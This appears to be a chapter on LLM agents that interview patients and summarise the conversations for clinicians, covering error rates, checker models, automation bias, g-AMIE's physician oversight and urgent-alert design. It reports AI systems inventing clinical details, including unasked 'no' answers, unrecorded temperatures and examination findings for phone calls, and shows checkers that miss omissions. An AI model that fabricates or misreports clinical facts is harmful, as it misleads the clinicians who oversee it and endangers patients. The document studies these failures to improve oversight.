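Most published error rates are for AI scribes, which turn a live consultation into a note. These rates are a rough guide to errors in an agent's digests. Conversations with an agent follow a known list of questions and are often typed, which rules out mishearing. But a doctor who checks a scribe's note was part of the consultation and may remember what the patient said, whereas Ruth's doctor was not there when she answered the agent's questions.

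For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to compare notes on mock GP consultations with the transcripts, sentence by sentence. GPT-4 wrote nearly all the notes. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% contained a hallucination, which here includes lost negations and invented causes as well as fabrications. The notes also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

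The doctors found 1,712 omitted sentences and 191 hallucinated ones, a ratio of nine to one. The ratio between the percentages is only just over two to one because the hallucination rate is a share of the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the much longer transcripts. A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, meaning that it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it, but there were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

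Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, found a similar pattern when they gave eight acted GP consultations to seven commercial scribes. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors and 60% of the most serious errors. Each product's summaries were roughly the same length whether the consultation took five minutes or eleven. If an agent's digest is always five lines long, it will probably leave out more for patients who have more to report.

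#### Why the rates vary so much

The prompt makes a large difference. In Asgari and colleagues' study, one prompt led to 24 major omissions across 25 consultations, and a revised prompt led to 10 on the same consultations. The revised prompt included instructions to keep quantities and important negatives, always record whether the patient had drug allergies, and mark missing information as unknown. The study's overall rates combine 18 experiments, some of which went badly, and may not apply to current models because the researchers used a 2023 version of GPT-4. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a scribe company.

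The measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The most common failures were missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines. When they applied different standards to a sample of the notes, the figure ranged from 28% to 97%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. A clinic should therefore ask how a vendor counted errors before comparing its rate with another vendor's.

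Clinicians make mistakes in summaries too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated health records, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. Asgari and colleagues found slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions in clinicians' notes than in AI-written ones. Comparing AI with clinicians makes sense for an AI scribe, which writes a note the doctor would otherwise write, but less sense for a chat agent, whose digest often replaces either nothing or the patient telling the doctor in person.

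#### Closer to an agent's digest

In two smaller studies, an LLM both asked the questions and recorded the answers. In *Performance Comparison of Junior Residents and ChatGPT* (Huang, Hsieh and Chang, 2024), people without medical training put ChatGPT's questions to actors playing patients. ChatGPT's records tended to leave out negative findings, such as the absence of fever, which doctors use to rule out illnesses, and some records contained fabrications. Most of the interviews used GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

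In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o interview simulated psychiatric patients and fill in a form from the transcripts. Across ten interviews, the form contained 21 definite answers on topics that nobody had raised. Six interviews by clinicians led to five such answers. All of them were negative, and nearly all were correct, because "no" is the usual answer to those questions. The answers are still fabricated, and they are harder to notice because they are usually correct and a psychiatrist who reads "no" will reasonably assume that someone asked.

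### What small losses add up to

Coverage in Ruth's first conversation was 80%. Suppose the digest keeps 95% of the relevant items that an agent's questions bring out:

**0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76**

The clinician then receives 76% of the relevant information, apart from anything the patient volunteers. Of the missing 24 percentage points, 20 were lost before summarising began. A perfect summary would raise the total only to 80%, whereas raising coverage to 90% would bring it to 85.5%. With these figures, a developer would gain more by improving the questions than by improving the summary.

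Fabrications accumulate differently, because one can be enough to mislead. Suppose a digest has 20 sentences and each has an independent 1.5% chance of containing a fabrication, close to the rate that Asgari and colleagues found for hallucinations. The chance that all 20 are clean is 0.985 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 74%:

**1 − 0.985²⁰ ≈ 0.26**

About 26% of such digests would contain at least one fabrication. If 44% of fabrications were major, as in that study, about 12% of digests would contain a major one. A shorter digest of five sentences would have about a 7% chance of containing any fabrication, but a nurse who reads thirty of these in a morning should still expect about two fabricated sentences.

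Errors are probably not independent, since a rambling or contradictory conversation may produce several at once while a simple one produces none. Fewer than 26% of digests would then contain errors, but those digests would contain more errors on average.

### Making a digest easier to check

#### Fixed formats

A fixed format gives every topic in the protocol its own line, so a gap is visible. The format needs separate entries for "no" and "not asked", as in RECOVER's extraction module. Without a "not asked" entry, a model has to leave the line blank or guess.

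The format can also create errors. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested produced physical examination findings for telephone consultations, in which nobody could have examined the patient. A chat agent cannot examine the patient either, so its digest should not have an examination heading. Fixed fields can also lose information, because a statement that fits none of them can be left out. RECOVER's thirteenth question, which asks about anything else, therefore needs its own field.

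Numbers are best copied from the record. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool whose LLM sometimes produced an average temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers tightened the prompt and had nurses confirm each note, but still considered the risk too high, so they stopped using the LLM for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly.

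Adding steps does not necessarily make the digest safer. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with a structured prompt on the same consultations. A newer model might do better, but a developer should test each extra step before assuming it helps.

#### Quotations and links

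Direct quotations preserve tone and uncertainty, which paraphrase tends to lose. A simple program can also check that the quoted words appear in the transcript. But an accurate quotation can mislead if the model picks the wrong part. For example, "It's fine" is an accurate quotation from Ruth's last answer, but it gives the opposite impression to the rest of what she said. If speech recognition has misheard the patient, a quotation will also present the error as the patient's own words.

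Links to the transcript let a clinician check a claim without reading forty messages, but busy clinicians may not follow them. The model also generates the links, and the linked message may not support the claim. Omissions have no link. To discover that Ruth's ibuprofen is missing from the digest, her doctor would have to read the transcript, which is the work the digest was supposed to save.

#### Asking the patient

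Patients know what they meant, so they can correct mistakes that nobody else would notice. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an agent that builds a summary during the conversation, under headings such as the reason for the visit, and tells patients how to open it. If Ruth read her summary, she would probably see at once that "has fallen" was wrong.

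She is less likely to notice that the ibuprofen is missing, because she may not know that it matters. People also tend to accept what an agent reads back to them, as the survey experiment with wrong categories showed. Confirmation works best if patients see the same text as the clinician, in words they understand. If the service rewrites the digest in medical shorthand afterwards, the clinician reads a version that the patient hasn't approved.

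#### A second model as checker

A second LLM can compare the digest with the transcript before anyone reads it. This works fairly well for claims in the text. Fox and colleagues cite a study of hospital summaries in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements.

Omissions are much harder to detect than added or altered facts, because there is no sentence to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared accurate consultation notes with copies that had one fact removed, added or altered. Eight versions of an LLM checker scored the flawed copy below the original 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or having the checkers vote did not solve the problem.

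The checker did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which turned "is anything missing?" into a series of specific questions. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Even that version missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions, so a digest that passes such a check may still be incomplete.

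Clinicians may not agree on what a summary is missing. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested a system that looks for omissions in LLM-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians each reviewed 250 of its suggestions. At least one of them considered 141 to be meaningful omissions, but both agreed on only 71. An ordinary LLM checker did worse, with corresponding figures of 83 and 17. These summaries came from hospital records, which are longer and messier than a conversation about blood pressure tablets.

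Digests are easier to check when the agent follows a protocol, because the protocol already lists much of what a checker should look for. Software could confirm that the digest contains an answer to each question Ruth was asked. This check would have missed the ibuprofen she mentioned in her first conversation, because no question in the protocol asked about it.

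## How clinicians read and check the digest

Ruth's doctor has about a minute to read the digest's five lines, decide which to trust, open the transcript if something looks odd, correct any mistakes and work out what to do. Correcting mistakes is the easiest step to skip, because the appointment can go ahead without it, but an uncorrected mistake can end up in Ruth's record.

A clinician who checks only what looks worrying will catch false alarms but miss false reassurance. The faulty digest of Ruth's second conversation reported that she had fallen and that she was happy with her treatment. Most doctors would ask about the fall, but few would open the transcript to check that she was really happy, so most would miss that she was fed up with her tablets.

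Good writing makes the guesses in a digest harder to spot. Readers make allowances for a colleague's scrawled note because it looks hurried, but an LLM writes a guess in the same tidy sentences as a fact. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that this fluency makes LLM output more believable. It also cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The review covered aviation, medicine and the military, and found that people are most likely to skip checks when they have many other things to attend to, as clinicians usually do.

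### g-AMIE

The fullest test of clinicians' checking involved g-AMIE, the version of Google's AMIE that leaves all advice to a doctor. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement asynchronous oversight: the agent interviews the patient, then a physician reviews the record at a convenient time and takes responsibility for any advice given. Unlike Ruth's doctor, this physician may never meet the patient and relies only on what is on the screen.

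#### The interview and the note

g-AMIE runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that is now several generations old. Its interview has three phases:

1. It takes a general history and updates a summary of the patient before each reply. It moves on when it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses, or when it reaches a limit on turns.
2. It asks questions that help it choose between those diagnoses, and revises the list as the patient answers.
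3. It presents a summary, asks for corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will see the transcript.

One published conversation shows why the last phase is useful. An actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. After hearing the summary, she added, "you haven't asked about this, but I think I should share it", and explained that her vomit had twice looked like coffee grounds, which is a sign of bleeding in the gut. But the summary had also left out the ibuprofen she had said she took for headaches, and she did not correct it. Ibuprofen is a common cause of stomach ulcers, the most likely diagnosis in her case. Among her risk factors, g-AMIE's note listed family history, diet and past smoking, but not ibuprofen.

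A separate module, the guardrail agent, checks every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to this patient, the module rewrites it, making at most three attempts per turn to limit the patient's wait. When the woman asked whether she might have cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged her worry and told her that a doctor would review the case.

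Information and advice can be hard to tell apart. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations and agreed on 80% of them. Gemini, given the guardrail's instructions, matched the final labels 96% of the time. Those labels came from the two students who agreed most with each other, so the 96% depends partly on how those two distinguished advice from information.

A third module writes a SOAP note. It starts with the Subjective and Objective parts, which summarise what the patient reported, and enters "N/A" under any heading the conversation did not cover. It then works out the Assessment and Plan from these parts and the transcript, and finally drafts a message to the patient. The reviewer therefore sees the AI's diagnosis alongside the patient's answers, whereas an agent like Ruth's would supply only the answers.

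#### The review screen

Before building their screen, the "clinician cockpit", Vedadi and colleagues met ten outpatient physicians one at a time by video. Each physician spent 20 minutes sketching an ideal screen and then explained it. All ten preferred the SOAP format, which they had used since training, and all wanted to see the conversation itself. They also wanted to be able to edit any part of the note.

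On the finished screen, the transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the message to the patient on the right. The reviewer can edit everything except the transcript, and then either sends the message or requests a follow-up consultation. Physicians who later used the screen also wanted options to phone the patient, order a test or, in an emergency, call an ambulance.

#### Sixty acted consultations

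The researchers tested the system with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which medical schools use to assess students. An actor plays a patient from a script, and examiners score the consultation. Half of the 60 scenarios in this OSCE involved conditions that physician assistants are expected to diagnose or manage alone under British guidance, and the other half did not.

Actors played each scenario three times by text chat: once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician, usually with no more than five years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants are American clinicians who treat patients with varying degrees of physician supervision. The human interviewers had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE, and they wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty physicians with more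 experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview. They were told to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Another 19 physicians rated the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning symptoms on the scenario's checklist that the interview covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
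| Correct condition listed first in the note | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 14.3% | 21% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Record good enough for later care | 80.0% | 75.0% | 53.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

Raters also found g-AMIE's notes more complete, accurate and readable. The exception was the Objective section, which g-AMIE often left empty even though the actors could report measurements such as temperature or blood pressure. That section would be among the most useful in a follow-up of someone like Ruth.

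The invented details were mostly minor, but one mistake shows how an error can spread through a note. g-AMIE missed that a patient had pain in the upper right of the abdomen, then cited the absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. The argument seemed sensible in the Assessment, so a reviewer could catch the mistake only by comparing the note with the transcript.

#### What the reviewers changed

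The reviewers made many edits. They judged that about 40% of sections needed changes that probably mattered clinically, most often in the Plan. They added tests, sent patients to more urgent care and shortened g-AMIE's long explanations. Vedadi and colleagues looked more closely at the edits and concluded that reviewers consistently corrected invented details.

Yet the independent raters saw little benefit from the edits. They judged that edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in about 7% of g-AMIE cases and reduced it in 22%. For notes by the two groups of clinicians, edits improved the diagnosis in 17% to 20% of cases. The raters also thought that reviewers had edited g-AMIE's message inappropriately in 43% of cases, and had made the right decision about whether to send it in only half.

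Part of this may be statistical, since a diagnosis that starts with a high score has more room to fall. Reviewers and raters also had different aims. Some reviewers edited with billing or other clinicians in mind, and no one had trained them for the task. Even so, physician sign-off did not reliably improve g-AMIE's notes. A health service that relies mainly on sign-off for safety should first measure which errors its own reviewers catch.

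Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians', probably because its notes were longer. The review still took around 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had in an earlier AMIE study. These figures come from different studies, and typing is slow, so the saving over a spoken appointment could be much smaller. In interviews, seven of the reviewers described editing as mentally demanding. They particularly disliked the Subjective section, which was often one large paragraph, and asked for bullet points.

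In *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025) warn against reading the table as showing that g-AMIE is better than clinicians. They worked on the study, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded it. They think the set-up "would likely significantly underestimate clinicians' capabilities". The researchers designed the workflow for an AI, and the clinicians had no training in it. Primary care physicians learn to take a history by testing possible diagnoses as they go, and the rule against giving advice probably disrupted that. The results do suggest that g-AMIE can produce notes physicians are willing to work from, at least when the patients are actors typing their answers.

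### Summaries of other patient data

Other researchers have studied how clinicians read summaries that combine several kinds of patient data. Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, built a dashboard for mental health clinicians. TheraTrack, by Wang and colleagues, is for therapists who assign homework. Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, tested summaries for professionals who help people reduce their risk of heart disease. Users of these tools also have to choose between trusting the summary and opening the data behind it, although none of the tools summarises a chat between a patient and an agent.

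| Tool | Who tried it | What it summarises | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | 16 mental health clinicians | Clinical notes, session transcripts, questionnaire scores, data from phones and wearables | Yes, between patient and clinician |
| TheraTrack | 14 therapists | Homework, journals, questionnaire scores, data from devices | No, though journals are in the patient's own words |
| Cardiac dashboard | 16 health professionals | Physical activity, sitting time, sleep, blood pressure | No |

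#### MIND

Zou and colleagues designed MIND over two months with five psychiatrists and psychologists. The clinicians found the first versions, which were mostly charts, overwhelming and hard to interpret. The final version shows short written findings on cards along a timeline, and the clinician can expand a card to see the data behind it. Fixed rules do part of the analysis, and an LLM writes the text.

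In the evaluation, 16 licensed clinicians used MIND and an ordinary dashboard to review simulated patients. They rated MIND higher for revealing relevant information they might otherwise miss (p < .001) and for supporting their decisions (p = .004). Chance is an unlikely explanation for these differences, but the p-values don't measure their size. The ratings are also clinicians' opinions of the tool, and a clinician can feel well informed by a summary that has left something out.

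#### TheraTrack

Wang and colleagues surveyed 27 therapists before designing TheraTrack, which lets each therapist choose what to display. A therapist treating insomnia might want a chart of sleep, while one treating depression might want a summary of journal entries. An LLM writes the summaries and answers typed questions about a client's records. Therapists can go from a statement in a summary to the original entry.

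The 14 therapists in the pilot said that TheraTrack reduced their mental effort. They used its links to check the summaries, and the links also made them trust the summaries more. That is good if the summaries are accurate, but a link can also reassure a therapist who never clicks it. How much the therapists relied on the AI varied with their experience and with how long they had used the tool. They also set up the screen differently for their own preparation than for use with a client in the room.

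#### The cardiac dashboard

Pakianathan and colleagues gave 16 professionals a year of made-up data on six patients at risk of heart disease. Each professional reviewed three patients with charts alone and three with charts plus LLM summaries, in random order, and adjusted each patient's exercise plan. They took about five to seven minutes per patient.

Fifteen of the 16 found the summaries valuable, but the measured benefits were less clear. The group averaged 24.5 points on a standard workload questionnaire with summaries and 27.4 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their confidence in their exercise plans was about the same, at 4.4 and 4.3 out of 5. The researchers did not assess whether the plans were better.

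The summaries changed how participants read. Many began with the text and then checked it against selected charts. One said that "my eyes would be more focused on confirming it", which would leave more time for the patient. Checking this way can catch errors in the summary, and one participant noticed that a summary had put a patient in a high blood pressure category that didn't match the readings. But a reader who is trying to confirm the summary has little reason to open a chart it doesn't mention.

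Participants who trusted the summaries more were also more confident in their plans. The correlation was moderate (0.46) and does not show which came first. Several participants were uneasy about this trust. One worried about colleagues "trusting a hundred percent and not thinking about it", and another expected people to become lazy.

### When the AI's view comes first

Ruth's first digest led with her skipped tablets. Skipping them is a good explanation for high blood pressure, and a doctor with one good explanation may stop looking for another, such as ibuprofen. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first piece of information. The line about the tablets was accurate, so anchoring can do harm even when everything in a digest is true.

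Experiments on automation bias have mostly tested whether doctors follow wrong advice, which is a more blatant problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

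Physicians who got the correct suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those who got the flawed ones scored 14 percentage points lower, and their first-choice diagnoses were 18.3 points less accurate. Patel reported these figures in a newsletter on healthcare innovation. Both groups had ChatGPT, so these gaps combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. A third group without AI would have separated the two. Still, the course did not teach these physicians to reject the flawed suggestions.

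#### Links that lower resistance

A study of skin conditions is directly relevant to the links that many digest designs include. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw an answer and its sources from an LLM system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own.

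CORA helped overall. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong. The results were more worrying in cases where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong.

| Physician's view of CORA's sources | Kept their own correct answer |
|---|---|
| No source supported CORA's wrong answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one source supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

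The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so those who were already unsure may have been more inclined to see support in them. But the pattern is plausible, because readers take a link as a sign that evidence exists, and a passage on the right topic can look like evidence for a claim it does not support. Suppose a digest records "no chest pain" and links to a message in which a patient wrote, "No, the chest pain went after an hour". A hurried doctor who clicks the link will see the words "no" and "chest pain" and move on.

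These physicians had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, and many still abandoned a correct answer. Asking clinicians to form their own view first may therefore help less than it seems. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. It also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not solve the problem.

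All these experiments involved AI that suggested a diagnosis or an answer. Their results apply fairly directly to g-AMIE, whose notes contain an Assessment, and less directly to a digest that only reports what Ruth said. A doctor may well be more critical of a diagnosis, which is a matter of opinion, than of a statement that the patient takes no painkillers. Clinicians would then be more likely to miss errors in digests. Researchers could test this by planting errors in digests and counting how many clinicians noticed them before acting.

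Leaving out the Assessment and Plan removes one source of anchoring and loses little, since the doctor has to reach a diagnosis anyway. The order of the remaining lines also matters. Ruth's digest could have started with her own words and listed her medicines in full before any explanation for her high readings.

### Did the doctors look?

To measure how an AI's advice affects doctors, researchers need to know whether the doctors saw it. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic in the United States, in June and July 2024. Patients first spent five minutes answering about 25 questions in a structured chat. The chat software, made by K Health, combines older machine-learning models with fixed rules. It gave the physician a summary of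 the symptoms, followed by suggested diagnoses, tests and treatments. The patient and physician then met by video.

Physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions, and the clinic had no record of whether they did. The AI and the physician agreed on everything in 56.8% of visits, which might mean that physicians followed the AI or that they reached the same conclusions independently.

Experienced physicians then compared the two sets of recommendations.

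| Rating | AI | Treating physician |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI scored better in 20.8% of visits, the physician in 11.3%, and the rest were ties. These results don't prove that doctors should defer to the AI. If physicians never scrolled down to the AI's suggestions, the study compares the AI with unaided doctors and doesn't measure how doctors use its advice. If they did read them, they rejected some good suggestions. The raters also knew which recommendations came from the AI, K Health paid for the study, and the sample left out 133 visits in which the AI had withheld its suggestions because it was unsure.

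The physicians' advantages are more relevant to digests. They did better when a patient's story changed between the chat and the video call. Some patients, for example, mentioned a recent Covid infection only to the doctor, or contradicted what they had typed about being short of breath. The physicians also corrected some diagnoses after seeing the patient on screen. In these cases the doctor had to ask again, because a transcript would only have confirmed what the patient had typed.

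A clinic that wants to know whether its digests are useful can easily have its software record when a clinician opens a digest, how long it stays on the screen and which links the clinician follows. Without these records, the digests' effect on care would be hard to interpret, because a digest that nobody opens can neither help nor mislead.

### How much checking fits into the time

Adults read plain English at roughly 240 words a minute. If Ruth's forty messages came to 600 words, her doctor would need two and a half minutes to read them all, but only 15 seconds to read a 60-word digest. So whether a clinician can check a digest depends heavily on the setting.

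| Setting | Time per patient | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded outpatient clinic (assumed) | 15 seconds | The digest only |
| Ruth's appointment | 1 minute | The digest and one or two links |
| Cardiac dashboard study | 5 to 7 minutes | A year of data and changes to an exercise plan |
| Psychiatrists using MindfulDiary | 5 to 10 minutes | Scores, summaries and some full conversations |
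| Raters in the Cedars-Sinai study | About 20 minutes | Chat answers, a transcript of the video visit and both sets of recommendations |

The times cover different work, so they are only a rough guide. The thorough check of one case in the last row took longer than the average visit to the Cedars-Sinai clinic, which lasted 17.7 minutes.

If a specialist in a busy Chinese hospital has 15 seconds to read a digest before the patient sits down, there is no time to open the transcript, and the only practical check is to ask the patient. The digest should make that easy by putting anything uncertain or missing near the top, such as "Other medicines: not asked". An open question, such as "Which tablets and painkillers have you taken this week?", could then reveal that Ruth has been taking ibuprofen.

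A doctor with a minute to check the digest can follow a link or two. The best ones to follow are for lines that would change the treatment if they were wrong, including reassuring ones. For Ruth, that means checking her other medicines before her swollen ankles, which the doctor will examine anyway. In the Boston study of AMIE, Google Research gave clinicians both a transcript and a summary before the visit. A doctor with a minute would have had time only to look something up in the transcript.

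Psychiatrists with five or ten minutes can read the conversations around a sudden change, as those using MindfulDiary did. They are unlikely to open a conversation from a week that looks uneventful, although a patient may have mentioned something important in it. Opening one such conversation at random for each patient would take a minute or two and sometimes show what the summaries tend to miss.

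Reviewers who will not see the patient need the most time, because they cannot ask the patient about anything missing from the digest. They include g-AMIE's physicians and a nurse who monitors patients recovering at home after surgery. If their service allows them only a minute, they can confirm that a digest makes sense but not that it is true. They should at least be able to send the patient a question without booking a consultation. g-AMIE's reviewers asked for something similar.

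Comparing a digest with its full transcript takes about 20 minutes, so a clinic can do this only for a small sample. If a service produced 100 digests a day and a clinician checked two of them, chosen at random, the checks would take about 40 minutes a day. After a month of 20 working days, the service would have checked 40 digests and would have a first estimate of how often its summaries leave out something important. The sample has to be random because clinicians report only the faulty digests whose mistakes they can see without checking the transcript.

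## Urgent disclosures and who is responsible for them

Suppose Ruth had told the agent at eleven on Tuesday night that her chest felt tight and that pain was spreading down her left arm. Her doctor would have read this on Thursday. Even a perfect digest would have come too late, because a heart attack needs treatment at once. A patient who tells a diary agent at two in the morning that he has been saving up his tablets also needs help at once.

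Paper diaries have the same delay, but patients don't expect a diary to reply. An agent replies within seconds, so a patient could reasonably think that someone at the clinic now knows what they reported.

### Ways to catch an urgent message

| Safeguard | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screening question | The agent asks every patient directly about, say, chest pain or thoughts of suicide | Patients may say no, and the list covers only what its writers thought of |
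| Keyword list | Program code looks for phrases such as "chest pain" | It flags "no chest pain" and misses "like an elephant sitting on me" |
| Model-based detection | An LLM or a smaller trained model judges the whole message or conversation | It can misread hints, and its mistakes are hard to predict |
| Crisis message | The agent tells the patient whom to call | The patient has to make the call |
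| Live alert | The software notifies a member of staff at once | Somebody has to be on duty |
| Staffed review | A person reads or listens to every conversation | It is expensive and may happen hours later |
| Exclusion | The service turns away patients at high risk | These patients may have the most to report |

Most services need several of these. The crisis message should come first because it works at any hour, but patients who are too ill or too hopeless to phone anyone need the alert. If an alert leads to an ambulance call, the crew needs an address, and Ruth's agent has her phone number but may not know where she is. If the nurse on duty does not accept an alert within a few minutes, the software should try someone else.

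MindfulDiary combined nearly all of these safeguards. A clinic should not use risk levels like Talk2Care's, which nobody tested, to decide who can wait.

In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked a committee of outside advisers about a hypothetical LLM that treats depression. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records their suggestions. Before using the app, patients would agree a plan with their clinician in case their symptoms got worse. The app could also have a "single tap" button for reaching more help, including emergency services. Such a button would suit an intake agent too, because it works even when the software has misunderstood the patient, although a patient who does not want help will not press it.

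### What the alerts cost

Suppose a service handles 1,000 check-ins, of which 10 are urgent. Its detector catches 90% of the urgent ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

**Real alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9**

**False alerts: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5**

Staff receive about 58 alerts, of which 9 are real, and one urgent case goes unnoticed. Even a detector that sounds accurate produces mostly false alarms when so few check-ins are urgent. If only one check-in in 1,000 were urgent, fewer than 2% of the alerts would be real. If 100 in 1,000 were urgent, as might happen in a clinic for severely ill patients, two-thirds would be real.

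The service can change the threshold, which is the confidence level at which the detector sends an alert. The rates below are invented, but the trade-off is typical. Staff time is based on ten minutes per alert.

| Threshold | Urgent cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | Alerts | Urgent cases missed | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 1% | 17 | 3 | 3 hours |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 58 | 1 | 10 hours |
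| Low | 98% | 20% | 208 | 0.2 | 35 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds two more urgent cases for about 42 extra alerts. Lowering it from middle to low adds roughly 187 alerts, or 31 hours of work, for each further case found. That might still be worth it to catch a heart attack, but a nurse who finds nothing wrong in 95% of alerts may start to skim them, and the low threshold would then catch fewer cases than calculated.

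Unlike an ordinary alarm, an agent can ask another question before calling anyone. If Ruth types that her chest "felt funny", it can ask whether this is happening now. If these questions removed four-fifths of the false alerts in the middle row without losing any real ones, staff would receive about 19 alerts. Some patients will play down a real emergency when the agent asks again, so a clear report of current chest pain should go to staff without further questions.

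The missed case is hard to find afterwards because it is one of about 940 conversations without an alert. A clinic that read 40 of these at random would have only a 4% chance of finding it. It is more efficient to look up patients who went to hospital as an emergency or died, and read what they had told the agent in the days before.

### CareCall

CLOVA CareCall, a phone service from the South Korean company NAVER, is an example of a service where low-paid people have to deal with what users tell an agent. It calls people who live alone, partly in response to a South Korean law on preventing "lonely deaths". Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI*, studied a pilot in Seoul. They observed six focus groups with 14 users and interviewed five users, five of the staff who monitored the calls, and ten of the developers.

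#### What the staff received

The agent phones once or twice a week and chats for two or three minutes in a female voice. It runs on HyperCLOVA, an LLM that NAVER trained on Korean text. At each turn, the model receives the conversation so far and 20 similar example dialogues, which steer it towards a polite reply.

After the call, separate software marks meals, sleep, general health, going out and exercise each as positive, negative or unknown. It also raises an alert for possible emergencies such as chest pain, dizziness, high fever or trouble breathing. Staff see these results on a dashboard, where they can also play the recording.

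By May 2022, 20 of South Korea's 226 municipalities were using CareCall. The Seoul pilot ran from June to August that year with 301 people aged from their 40s to their 60s, most of them on a basic state benefit. The city hired 14 part-time workers, called teleoperators, to monitor the calls. If a recording suggested a problem, they told their team and phoned the person. If they were still concerned after the call, they wrote a report for the municipality's social care staff. The agent's calls supplemented the check-up calls that most users already received from officials.

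#### Work saved and work added

Each teleoperator interviewed looked after 20 to 28 people and worked 16 hours a week. One with 26 people said that phoning them all twice a week would be "mentally and physically exhausting", because a human call could stray off topic and last half an hour. At that length, the calls would take 26 hours a week, while listening to every CareCall recording would take a little over two. Half an hour is a long call, though, and one user complained that officials asked only a question or two, so the real saving, which nobody measured, was probably smaller.

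The teleoperators learned more from the recordings than from the five marks. They found out which users had friends and a job and which spent all day in bed, and concentrated on the second group. Two of them discovered from the conversations that users had been in hospital, and phoned them to ask why.

But users also asked the agent for help that nobody had planned for, such as free lunches, a repaired refrigerator, money for a doctor, and someone to go with them to the appointment. In some other municipalities, the welfare officers who monitored the calls could enrol a person in a meal programme, but Seoul's teleoperators could only sympathise and pass the request on. One teleoperator found it frustrating to hear the agent suggest seeing a doctor after a user had explained that he was ill and short of money.

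#### What users expected

Many users were afraid of collapsing with nobody there. One had applied for every check-up call available and said, "I am most concerned about dying alone." Another had already had a stroke. They wanted CareCall to recognise an emergency and call an ambulance.

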